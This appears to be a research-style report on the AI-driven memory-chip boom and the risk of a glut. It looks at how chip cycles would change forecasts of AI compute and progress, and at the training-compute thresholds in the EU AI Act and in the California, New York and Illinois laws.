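Willy Shih, a professor at Harvard Business School who has followed the chip industry since the 1980s, described the boom to Roytburg as the "same cycle, except bigger amplitude". He thinks it will end in overbuilding and a price crash, as earlier booms did.

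The investment plans support him. In June 2026 South Korea's president announced a $576 billion investment drive led by SK Hynix and Samsung, according to The Next Web's *The AI boom broke the memory market*. Such totals usually cover many years, and companies can cancel later stages, but the plan still fits poorly with the claim that memory makers are holding back. They may be careful about each fab and still overbuild together, because each company plans for the same growth in AI.

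Some of the demand may also be exaggerated. In 2025 OpenAI reportedly secured agreements for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, about 40% of world output, according to CSIS. All data centres are projected to use about 70% of output in 2026. If OpenAI bought the full amount, it would therefore take more than half of all data-centre memory, though it had only 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The agreements look more like an upper limit than a purchase plan. But other buyers had good reason to order early and to order more than they needed, because they could have lost access to 40% of supply.

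Inflated orders are hard to tell from real need while the shortage lasts. TrendForce attributes much of the third-quarter price rise to North American cloud companies, which ordered additional server memory after completing their long-term agreements, according to 第一财经's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026). The companies may have needed more than they had expected, or they may have been building up stocks before the next price increase. Take-or-pay terms discourage exaggeration in the long-term agreements, because customers have to pay for what they order, but not in the additional orders.

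The weakest part of the case for a glut is that AI developers could learn to use less memory. A model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, but half a terabyte at four bits. Developers have been compressing models throughout the boom, and memory demand has grown anyway because they used the savings to run larger models and serve more people. Efficiency would cause a glut only if it improved faster than use grew.

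### Have long-term agreements held before?

A high share of revenue under long-term agreements is by itself weak evidence that the memory cycle is over. During the pandemic boom, Micron told investors that such agreements covered about three-quarters of its revenue, up from about a tenth five years earlier. Most of them ran for a year and set quantities but not prices. When the bust came, they did not protect Micron, and its DRAM revenue fell by 51% in fiscal 2023.

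Today's agreements are longer and some have stricter terms, so the polysilicon market may be a better guide. Polysilicon, the refined silicon in solar panels and chips, was so scarce in the mid-2000s that buyers signed take-or-pay contracts for ten years or more. Spot prices then fell from over $400 a kilogram in 2008 to less than $20 in 2012. The German panel maker SolarWorld stopped buying at the prices it had agreed with Hemlock, an American supplier. Hemlock sued, and in 2017 an appeals court upheld an award of almost $800 million, but SolarWorld had become insolvent earlier that year.

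The contract was enforceable, but SolarWorld couldn't afford to honour it. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are much richer and could pay for memory they no longer wanted, but smaller cloud companies that depend on borrowed money might not be able to. Memory makers also need large customers' future orders, so a supplier might agree to lower prices on an old contract to win a place in a customer's next generation of machines.

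The agreements' price terms matter as much as their quantity terms. TrendForce reports that agreements now cap the price of nearly half of DRAM purchases. Caps protect buyers in a shortage but do not protect makers in a glut. Counterpoint expects the agreements to support prices, but they will do so only if they contain minimum or fixed prices. Kiplinger puts Micron's 16 multi-year deals at $22 billion "to start", about half of what the company took in during one quarter of 2026, although later deliveries could be worth much more.

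Agreements can also make prices less stable for sales they don't cover. If agreements cover 70% of supply, demand falls by 10% and customers keep buying the agreed amounts, the whole reduction falls on the other 30%, where demand drops by a third. The same arithmetic applies in a shortage. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports that industry sources expect leading makers' DRAM supply to shrink by 30 to 50% over two to three quarters, while TrendForce expects total shipments to keep growing. Both can be right if the cuts fall on buyers without agreements, such as the companies that make memory modules for PCs. *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* (Han, 2026) reports that the imbalance between supply and demand is set to worsen in 2027 as memory makers sign more agreements.

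In late 2026, some Chinese cloud companies reduced their planned purchases of server DRAM, but only those outside their long-term agreements, according to GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026). North American companies took most of what they gave up. The agreements held, but this was a weak test because memory was still scarce and prices were still rising. The harder test will come when customers can buy the same memory elsewhere for half the contract price. Agreements of three to five years signed in 2026 will expire between 2029 and 2031, so many will still be in force when the largest new fabs open.

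### When supply could catch up

Estimates of the opening dates differ little. Roytburg expects new fabs from the main memory makers to reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028, Counterpoint expects most of them in 2028, and the research firm Omdia thinks no major new site will matter before 2028. SK Hynix plans to open one new fab in early 2027 and two more between the end of 2028 and mid-2029. New supply will therefore arrive in stages over more than two years, much of it after 2028.

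Prices could start falling earlier if demand weakens. 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026) reports TrendForce's view that DRAM buying slowed slightly from the start of the fourth quarter of 2026. Companies were reviewing their plans for 2027 and 2028 for reasons unrelated to new memory fabs: US policy might delay data centres, Nvidia might change how it finances smaller AI cloud companies, and international tensions were affecting where advanced chips could go.

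| Forecaster | Product | Expected turn |
|---|---|---|
| TrendForce | NAND flash | Flat to 5% lower in the first quarter of 2027 |
| Counterpoint | DRAM | Prices stabilise around mid-2027 |
| TrendForce | DRAM | Flat from mid-2027, first fall in early 2028 |
| TrendForce, weaker case | DRAM | First fall in the fourth quarter of 2027 |
| GF Securities | DRAM modules | Price halves in 2028 |
| Morningstar | Memory | Downturn in 2029 |
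| Adata's chairman | DRAM | Shortage lasts another decade |

All of these forecasters except Adata's chairman expect the increases to end by 2029. They disagree mostly about when the fall will come and how deep it will be, and their dates are closer together than the headlines suggest.

How far prices fall matters more than when they fall for judging whether the old cycle has returned. GF Securities, a Chinese brokerage, expects DRAM modules to fall from a peak of $16 per gigabyte in 2027 to $8 in 2028, and by up to 75% in its most extreme scenario, according to TechRadar's *Memory prices could start to fall in 2028*. At $8 per gigabyte, or $1 per gigabit, memory would cost roughly what server memory did at the peak of the 2018 boom. Even the extreme scenario leaves the price at $0.50 per gigabit, above the $0.20 to $0.30 that Counterpoint gives as the earlier level. Memory prices could therefore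 have one of their steepest falls on record and still remain above their old level.

These forecasts changed quickly in November 2026. On 6 November TrendForce expected DRAM price increases to gain momentum in early 2027. On 18 November it forecast that increases would shrink from 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027 to 0–5% in each of the last two quarters. A week later it lowered its 2027 revenue forecasts to $1,153 billion for DRAM and $419 billion for NAND, according to IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). Goldman Sachs cut its target prices for Samsung and SK Hynix shares the same week, though it thought DRAM supply in 2027 might be the tightest in fifteen years.

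TrendForce's lower forecast has DRAM revenue growing by 69% in 2027 even with nearly flat prices, because most of that growth would already have happened by the end of 2026. Its figures imply revenue of about $682 billion for 2026 and $238 billion for the final quarter. If revenue stayed at that quarterly level, 2027 would still end up 39% above 2026, so annual growth can remain high after a boom has stopped.

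### Can AI revenue pay for the memory?

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are on course to spend about $650 billion on data centres in 2026, up from $217 billion in 2024, according to CSIS. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast that investment by the major cloud companies would grow 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, with memory making up 47% of that investment in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

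These figures imply that cloud companies will invest slightly less in everything other than memory in 2027 than in 2026. For every $100 they invested in 2025, they would invest $198 in 2026, including $93 in memory and $105 in everything else. In 2027 they would invest $297, including $202 in memory and $95 in everything else. TrendForce made this forecast in August, before it lowered its expectations for memory, so the 68% share for memory may be too high. But Morgan Stanley also expects memory to account for more than half of cloud investment in 2027.

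If the equipment lasts five years and investors want a 10% return, each $100 billion of this spending has to earn roughly $26 billion a year after electricity, staff and other running costs. The $650 billion for 2026 would have to earn about $171 billion a year. If the four companies then spent 50% more in 2027, that would have to earn a further $257 billion a year. The true figures are lower to the extent that buildings last longer than five years and some of the equipment serves ordinary cloud customers.

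The largest cloud companies can cover a shortfall for a time with income from advertising, retail and software. Specialist AI cloud companies, or "neoclouds", have no such income and depend more on lenders and on suppliers such as Nvidia. A change in Nvidia's financing could therefore reduce memory orders even if the number of AI users kept growing. The Next Web adds that AI developers, many of which are not yet profitable, pay more to rent computing power when memory prices rise.

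High memory prices are part of why AI investment is hard to pay back. If memory accounted for 68% of the 2027 budget and its price halved, the same equipment would cost 34% less, and the income needed from it would fall from $257 billion to about $170 billion a year. A collapse in memory prices would hurt memory makers and help their largest customers, and it could happen without a collapse in AI. Kerwin's forecast of a downturn in 2029 is based only on new supply and assumes no slowdown in demand for AI.

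A fall in AI spending would hurt memory makers much more than a supply glut in which buyers get more memory for less money, because it could come while the new fabs were opening. Customers would stop wanting both HBM and server memory, and phone and PC makers could not quickly absorb so much. The difference between these two kinds of bust matters more than whether the cycle has ended.

### Signs of a turn

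Large memory customers negotiate contract prices, usually every quarter, while traders and smaller buyers pay spot prices that can change daily. Spot prices tend to be higher in a shortage, and when they fall below contract prices, customers start to ask for discounts. Read's *Memory Spot Price Update* reported that in June 2026 buyers on the spot market were resisting higher prices, and the price of common DDR4 chips rose only 0.28%. But in July, Han's *DDR5 module spot prices hit record highs* (2026) reported that spot prices for the newer DDR5 were still climbing even as contract increases slowed.

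A brief fall in spot prices would be weaker evidence of a downturn now than in earlier cycles. Long-term agreements have left a smaller spot market, so a few traders selling their inventory can move the price. A fall that lasted several months and spread to contract prices would be much stronger evidence.

Inventories could give an earlier warning, but the most important ones are hard to see. Memory makers report their stocks every quarter, but cloud companies don't usually disclose how much unused memory they hold, and they have good reason to hold a lot during a shortage. TrendForce's weaker scenario, in which DRAM prices fall before the end of 2027, assumes that buyers throughout the supply chain begin to use up their stocks. Their orders would then fall below their consumption, and memory makers could mistake the drop in orders for a collapse in demand.

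Cancelled orders are evidence of weaker demand only if no one else buys the memory. When Chinese cloud companies cut their orders in late 2026, other buyers took the DRAM but not all of the flash. Phone and PC makers were also fitting smaller drives, and TrendForce expects the supply of flash bits to grow by 25 to 30% in 2027. The contract price of one common flash chip stayed flat in October 2026 after rising for 21 months. Flash prices are therefore likely to fall before DRAM prices. That would show that the AI boom hasn't ended the memory cycle, but it would be weaker evidence about DRAM, which has fewer suppliers and no comparable increase in supply before 2028.

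For DRAM, the strongest evidence would be whether customers keep their purchase commitments. If large cloud companies ask to delay deliveries or renegotiate prices, the agreements are no stronger than those of 2022. If they keep paying more than the spot price for a year or longer, memory makers will have protection they lacked in every earlier bust.

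## What a chip cycle does to forecasts of AI compute

How badly a boom or bust upsets a compute forecast depends on the forecaster's method. Some forecasters extend past growth, some divide expected spending by the price of compute, and others count the chips that factories will be able to make. A jump in memory prices can ruin a forecast based on spending but barely affect a count of chips, while a collapse in orders affects all three kinds of forecast.

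### Trends, budgets and factory output

The simplest way to forecast AI compute is to assume that growth will continue. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, defends this as the natural baseline. The method is to measure how fast each input to AI has grown, look for the causes, and project the same growth unless something obvious will prevent it. If growth continues this way, the installed capacity of leading AI chips would grow 2.3-fold a year until 2030. By then, the largest models would take about 1,000 times as much training compute as those of 2025. A single frontier training run uses only about 2.5% of installed capacity, so training compute can grow faster than installed capacity for several years.

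A forecast of AI compute depends heavily on the starting year of the trend it extends. Compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the surge after ChatGPT, and five years of growth at that rate would multiply it by 391. Five years at the 2.5-fold annual rate since 2024 would multiply it by 98.

Some forecasters estimate compute by dividing spending by the price of a unit of compute. With spending growing by 70% a year, the result depends on how fast chips' performance per dollar improves. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that it has improved by 49% a year since 2023, after inflation. This raises the expected growth in compute from 2.2-fold to 2.5-fold a year (1.7 × 1.49). But performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to account for most new spending. A forecaster who relied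 on the flat period would have expected compute to grow no faster than spending.

The same method works for a single developer. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI expected this to buy about four times as much computing power as the 2025 spending, allowing for better chips.

Supply-side forecasts start from factory capacity. Dean (2025) made one in *Compute Forecast* for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Dean expected makers to double their advanced packaging and HBM capacity each year, but to lose some of the gain because newer chips are harder to make. The total area of AI chips would therefore grow about 1.65-fold a year. Performance per unit of area would grow 1.35-fold, so total compute would grow about 2.2-fold (1.65 × 1.35). After 2027, Dean expected a shortage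 of logic wafers to slow growth in chip area to about 1.25-fold a year and growth in compute to 1.7-fold.

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) also considers electricity supply. It estimates that American data centres could have 90 gigawatts of capacity in 2030, of which other computing would need 60. If the largest AI company had a third of the remaining 30 gigawatts and put 80% of its share into one training run, the run would have about 8 gigawatts. For chips, the central estimate is that developers could devote 100 million H100-equivalents to a training run, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. The range is wide mainly because the growth of packaging and HBM output was uncertain.

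### How the forecasts have done

| Forecast | Made in | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip output grows 30–100% a year | 2024 | Probably about 85% a year |
| 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | April 2025 | About 20 million sold, 12–16 million running |
| 40 million at the end of 2026 | April 2025 | About 52 million sold, at the latest growth rate |
| Installed capacity grows 2.3-fold a year | 2025 | About threefold in 2025, then 2.6-fold |

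The 85% and 52 million figures are rough calculations. The first comes from dividing the 2.5-fold growth in computing power by Dean's 1.35-fold improvement in chips. The second is based on the assumption that the stock grows 2.6-fold during 2026, the latest annual growth in compute capacity according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

Dean's forecast for 2025 was only 10% below Epoch AI's count of chips sold, partly because two errors offset each other. Dean started from 8.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and expected the stock to grow 2.1-fold. Epoch AI's later figures imply that the stock started at about 6.7 million and tripled. Had Dean started from 6.7 million and assumed the same 2.1-fold growth, the forecast would have been 14 million.

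Dean expected AI data centre spending to reach $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. In May 2026 Epoch AI wrote that AI investment was already approaching a rate of $1 trillion a year. Spending was running up to a year ahead of Dean's forecast, but compute was only three or four months ahead, at 52 million instead of 40 million. Higher memory prices could explain the difference, though the two spending figures may not cover the same things.

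As with forecasts of chip sales, agreement between these forecasts is weak evidence that they are right, because they share many inputs. Dean took the 1.35-fold improvement in chips from Epoch AI, and Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* draws heavily on Dean's forecast. All of them also cover a period in which demand kept rising, so their record doesn't show how accurate they would be in a bust.

### Will longer projects slow growth down?

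Investors are unlikely to commit a trillion dollars before they know whether a hundred billion has paid off. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from September 2025, argues that this caution will slow compute growth because larger projects take longer to show results. A company can buy tens of thousands of chips in about half a year. A very large data centre takes one to three years, and a new leading-edge fab takes four to five. Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, which was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the article estimates that longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

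A delay of five years requires investors to wait for results at every step. If each tenfold increase in cost adds a year, a single trillion-dollar project would take less than two years longer than a $15 billion project today. But if OpenAI expands five times by a factor of 2.2, and each expansion has to wait for the results of the previous one, the extra waits are about 0.3, 0.7, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.7 years, or about five years in total. Most of this delay disappears if investors pay for the next project before the last one is finished.

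AI companies have not waited so far. OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026, and Anthropic's has grown fourfold a year, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's plans that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Some projects are also now expected sooner. The 2025 article expected Meta's Hyperion data centre in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects it to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. The argument could still prove right later, when growth depends on new fabs as well as new data centres.

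### What expensive memory does to a budget

Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63% of the cost of a chip's components in late 2025. At that share, if the price of memory doubles, a chip designer who used to pay $100 for a chip's components would pay $163. The old budget would then buy 61% as many chips (100 ÷ 163), and a doubled budget would buy 1.23 times as many as before. A forecaster who assumed constant prices would have expected the doubled budget to buy twice as many.

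For any memory share s and any change in its price by a factor m, the calculation is

chips bought = growth in budget ÷ (1 + s × (m − 1))

This calculation assumes that each chip needs as much memory as before, that other components cost the same, and that the designer can get as many chips as it can pay for. The memory share is also uncertain. Across Epoch AI's widest range, 54 to 73%, the old budget would buy between 58 and 65% as many chips as before.

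Cloud companies face a smaller percentage increase if designers pass on only the extra cost, because cloud companies also pay for the designers' profit, networking, cooling and buildings. Suppose components make up a quarter of the price of a finished chip, so that HBM makes up 16%. The table shows how many chips an unchanged budget would buy.

| Price of HBM | Designer's component budget | Cloud company's chip budget |
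|---|---|---|
| Halves | 146% | 109% |
| Rises by half | 76% | 93% |
| Doubles | 61% | 86% |
| Quadruples | 35% | 68% |

If designers instead raise their prices by the same percentage as their costs, to protect their profit margins, the increase affects cloud companies more. They also have to buy ordinary server memory, whose price has risen even faster.

These figures describe what one buyer can afford. World output depends on how much HBM the memory makers can produce, and in a shortage the price mainly determines who gets it. If there is enough HBM for 30 million chips, doubling its price doesn't change that number, but a forecaster who divides world spending by last year's prices will overestimate compute. In a glut the same method underestimates it, because memory gets cheaper.

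### When deliveries fall but the stock keeps growing

The installed base can keep growing when deliveries fall, even as owners retire old chips. Suppose companies have 50 million H100-equivalents, receive another 60 million during the year and retire 10 million, which leaves them with 100 million. If deliveries halve to 30 million the next year and retirements stay the same, the base still grows to 120 million. A forecast that the base would double again, to 200 million, would be two-thirds too high. The base would shrink only if deliveries fell below 10 million.

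A long slump would do more damage. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an AI chip at three to six years. If the chips in this example last five years, the 60 million delivered in the boom year will all retire at about the same time. If deliveries are still 30 million a year by then, the installed base will shrink by 30 million that year.

The leading developers can keep increasing their compute for a while even when the world's total hardly grows, by taking a larger share of it. If a company with 12% of the world's compute quadrupled its own in a year while the total grew by only 20%, its share would rise to 40% (12 × 4 ÷ 1.2). It couldn't do this for a second year, because it would need 133% of the total. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute between them, grow a third faster than the total, and reach about 80% within five years. A slump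 in 2027 would therefore leave the leading developers more room to increase their share than one in 2031.

A bust in the chip market doesn't have to reduce deliveries of AI chips. The amount of new AI compute grew about sixfold in 2023, during the memory bust, but AI accounted for only a small share of memory demand then. Most memory now goes into servers, so AI compute could keep growing like that through another memory bust only if new fabs, rather than weaker AI demand, caused the glut.

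### From lost growth to lost time

A shortfall in compute is easier to judge as a delay. If compute doubles each year for two years instead of quadrupling each year, it grows by a factor of 4 rather than 16. The shortfall is a factor of four, which equals one year of growth at the old pace. If annual quadrupling then resumes, compute reaches every later level one year late.

As with memory bits, the same proportional shortfall causes a longer delay when normal growth is slower. A fourfold shortfall equals one year of growth at fourfold a year, a year and a half at 2.5-fold and two years at twofold. World compute has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so the same shortfall would delay it longer than it would delay a developer whose compute normally quadruples each year.

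If growth never recovers, the delay depends on how much more compute a developer needs. A developer that needs 1,000 times its present compute would get there in about ten years if its compute doubled every year, instead of about five if it quadrupled. One that needs only four times as much would be delayed by one year.

### What slower compute growth could do to AI progress

Developers also improve their algorithms, so less compute doesn't translate directly into less capable AI. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) try to account for both in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure capability by the time horizon, a metric from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. An AI agent's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the software tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months.

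In their model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the quality of the algorithms A:

Y = F(A × C)

Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which need compute of their own, E:

rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Dividing by A gives the algorithms' growth rate, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. This rate can stay constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run algorithms improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute.

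Both the time horizon and OpenAI's compute have grown at roughly constant exponential rates. Whitfill and colleagues infer that F is a power law, in which the same percentage increase in A × C always produces the same percentage increase in the horizon. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of total compute, then

growth in time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth in compute

where γ is the exponent of the power law. These are logarithmic growth rates, so a developer whose compute doubles every year instead of quadrupling has half the growth. The time horizon would then double every 14 months instead of every seven.

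Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but share nearly the same training algorithms. A single slope for all the models explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, and 95% after a correction for models that had not used their training compute as efficiently as possible. Progress seemed to level off slightly among the largest models, and the researchers do not treat the result as decisive.

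The projection of future compute uses OpenAI's own spending forecasts to 2030, as reported in the press, and assumes that compute per dollar keeps improving at its 2018 to 2025 rate. On these assumptions, OpenAI's compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. AI agents would reach a time horizon of one month at a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, they would reach it seven years later than on the old trend. This delay is longer because the 80% horizon is shorter today, so more of the growth needed to reach one month comes after the slowdown begins.

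Much of the delay comes from the assumption that algorithms improve more slowly when compute does. The test on Llama and Qwen can't check this because it holds algorithms constant. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. If that rate held while growth in training compute fell from fourfold to twofold a year, the product A × C would grow sevenfold a year instead of 14-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that is 74% of the old growth, not 50%, so the time horizon would double about every nine and a half months instead of every 14.

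Research labour could explain such a result. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add it to their model and find the same slowdown only if labour and compute slow down together. A crash might well reduce both, but AI systems that do research could keep the supply of labour growing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that there is a good chance AI could improve its own algorithms faster and faster without more hardware. Whitfill and colleagues assume this will not happen, so their forecast would no longer hold if it did.

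Evidence since 2025 also casts doubt on a fixed link between compute and progress. An April 2026 report by Jean-Stanislas Denain and Alexander Barry, listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of capability. The main cause was reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI's trend for training compute shows no comparable acceleration. Compute may still have mattered. *AI in 2030* argues that the method worked only once models were large enough. But such a jump can offset a year or more of slower growth in compute, and the fixed-link model does not account for it.

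OpenAI's forecasts are also a poor guide to a cycle. The company made them during a boom, and they show growth slowing gradually as budgets become very large. In a bust, the slowdown could come earlier and end sooner. The paper also assumes that compute per dollar improves steadily, which leaves out memory prices, so its compute estimates are probably too high for a shortage. The seven-year delay is best read as the effect of a permanent slowdown. In the same model, a two-year slump followed by a full recovery would cause a delay of about a year.

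### If investment in AI crashed

AI investment is now large enough for a crash to affect the whole economy. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimate that AI investment contributed about one percentage point of American economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025, almost 40% of the total. Investment in information technology contributed less at the height of the dot-com boom.

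On the blog of Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and its risks, a reader argued that AI progress is unusually sensitive to investment, because exponential improvement in compute and algorithms depends on exponential growth in money and researchers, which a crash would stop. Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in investment would slow AI down a great deal, but said that share prices could fall without investment falling much, and that past investment had already secured much of the coming growth in compute. The effects of a cut might take a couple of years to appear, he said, and further advances could have attracted new money by then. The reader accepted this and became less worried that lower investment and slower progress would reinforce each other.

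Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so those already under construction would keep opening after a crash. Chip orders are less secure, because an owner can leave a finished building partly empty. Around the 2001 slump, the large chipmaker that Terwiesch and colleagues studied cancelled almost half of its early equipment orders. Todd also noted that his argument had weakened since he first made it, because companies now spend more of their income on AI and borrow more of the money for it.

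Cheaper memory would soften a crash. If the price of HBM halved, the same component budget would buy 46% more chips. Designers who cut that budget by 30% could then still buy 2% more chips than before (0.7 × 1.46 = 1.02), while those who cut it by half could buy 27% fewer. Deliveries would stop growing in the milder case, but the installed base would still grow. Memory makers' revenue would fall steeply in both cases, so anyone who judged the loss of compute from their accounts would greatly overestimate it.

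A crash would affect some developers more than others. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute and rely on investors to cover part of the cost, while Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute and has advertising income. Compute rents would fall as customers left, so a developer that still had money could expand cheaply. The compute used to train the largest model could therefore keep growing while total investment fell, though a different company might train that model.

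### The fibre glut of 2001

The telecom bust shows that equipment can pass to new owners after the investors who paid for it lose their money. In the late 1990s, telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. Many expected internet traffic to double every few months, but it was doubling only about once a year. When the boom ended in 2001, only a few per cent of the long-distance fibre in the United States carried any traffic. Network prices collapsed, and Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002. A Singaporean company bought 61.5% of Global Crossing, which had listed assets of about $22 billion, for $250 million.

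New construction stayed low for years, as people who fear a large slowdown would expect. But internet traffic kept growing, because the cables were already in the ground and their new owners could use them cheaply. The crash hurt investors and equipment makers far more than it hurt the network's users.

AI has much less spare capacity than the telecom companies had, and spare chips could support growth for much less time than spare fibre did. If 5% of a network is in use and traffic doubles every year, filling it takes more than four years. *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to produce it grows 3.4-fold, although it calls the demand figures highly uncertain. If half of all AI chips became idle and demand kept growing tenfold a year, they would all be busy again in less than four months. If demand only doubled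 each year, this would take one year.

Chips also age faster than fibre, which can stay in use for decades and carry more data as the equipment at each end improves. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that a median of 3.9 years passes between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. Performance per dollar has been improving by 49% a year, so after four years the same money buys nearly five times as much computing performance. The energy efficiency of leading chips improves by about 40% a year, so a four-year-old chip needs almost four times as much electricity as a new one for the same work. In a glut, owners would keep running old chips as long as the rent covered the electricity, but those chips would contribute little to the next generation of large models.

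The fibre case therefore supports the view that a crash would do modest damage, but only for a short crash. For a year or two, developers could use the existing chips at lower prices. After four or five years without much new investment, most of those chips would be old or gone. Buildings and power connections last longer, as fibre does, and would speed up a later recovery because companies could put new chips into old data centres.

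### Putting a cycle into a forecast

Forecasters can avoid the largest price errors by predicting physical quantities first and money afterwards. Dean's supply-side forecast for the end of 2026 looks too low by a factor of about 1.3. WSTS's forecast of 2026 chip sales, made four months later, was too low by a factor of 2.25. The two forecasts cover different things, and this was a single boom, but most of the difference comes from memory prices. A forecaster using physical quantities would start with HBM output, packaging capacity and electricity, find which of these allows the fewest chips, and then estimate what buyers would have to pay for them.

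The physical unit in a forecast has to suit the question. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when computing power grew 2.6-fold. Agents depend heavily on memory, and newer chips have more of it and move data faster. A forecast of HBM is therefore more useful than a count of H100-equivalents for estimating how many agents companies can run. That number also depends on which model the agents use. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents based on efficient open models.

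The scenarios in the table show how much forecasts of AI compute depend on the chip cycle. They start with 52 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, about 32 million of which arrived that year, and exclude retirements. The last column shows how far behind the trend the stock would be at the end of 2028.

| Deliveries in 2027 and 2028 | Stock, end of 2027 | Stock, end of 2028 | Behind trend |
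|---|---|---|---|
| Grow 2.5-fold each year | 132 million | 332 million | – |
| Stay at 32 million | 84 million | 116 million | 1.1 years |
| Halve, then grow 2.5-fold | 68 million | 108 million | 1.2 years |
| Halve and stay there | 68 million | 84 million | 1.5 years |

The stock grows by at least 60% over the two years in every case. But the trend forecast for 2028 is about three times too high if deliveries stay level, and four times too high if they halve and stay there. A forecast that gives only a growth rate doesn't show this difference.

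The probabilities of these scenarios are harder to estimate than their outcomes. Hutcheson's record of chip downturns implies a 37% chance that one will begin within two years. If a downturn always led to one of the three weaker scenarios, each equally likely, the average forecast for the end of 2028 would be about 250 million, a quarter below the trend. That assumption is probably too pessimistic, since AI deliveries grew throughout the 2023 downturn. But the next downturn may affect AI more, because AI now accounts for much more of the chip market, and prices and construction plans are unusually high.

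A two-year forecast range should extend further below the trend than above it. Most new memory fabs won't reach volume production before 2028, so supply can't easily rise far above the trend before then, while buyers can cut their orders within months. For the end of 2028, a range from about 80 million to 400 million H100-equivalents would include all four scenarios and leave some room for faster growth. For later years, the range should also extend further above the trend, because the new fabs will be open and could supply another boom.

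## What a chip cycle does to compute thresholds

Forecasters can correct a compute forecast every few months, but a compute threshold may stay in law for years. The leading models of December 2026, at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, are already above every threshold in the main AI laws, so they would remain covered even in a severe bust. A chip cycle matters more for developers trailing the leaders, because it affects when their models cross a threshold and therefore how many companies and models a regulator has to supervise.

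### The thresholds in December 2026

The European Union has the lowest threshold, at 10²⁵ FLOP. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this has "high impact capabilities", according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The developer must notify the Commission and must assess and reduce the model's systemic risks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand access to these models and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

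California set its threshold ten times higher. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. Every developer of such a model must publish a report when it releases one and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and comply with it.

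The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same two figures. The Illinois governor signed the state's law on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that the final version kept the 10²⁶ figure.

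| Law | Training compute | Revenue test for the main duties | In force | Who can change the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | $500 million | January 2026 | Legislature, with yearly advice from January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | $500 million | January 2027 | Legislature, with yearly advice from January 2028 |
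| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations | $500 million | January 2027 | Legislature, with yearly advice from January 2029 |

The date of the first Illinois report comes from the engrossed bill, an earlier version than the one the governor signed.

The Commission can change its threshold most quickly, by adopting a delegated act that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within a few months. In the three American states, officials can only recommend a change. New York's law lets the supervising office write implementing rules but doesn't expressly let it change the threshold.

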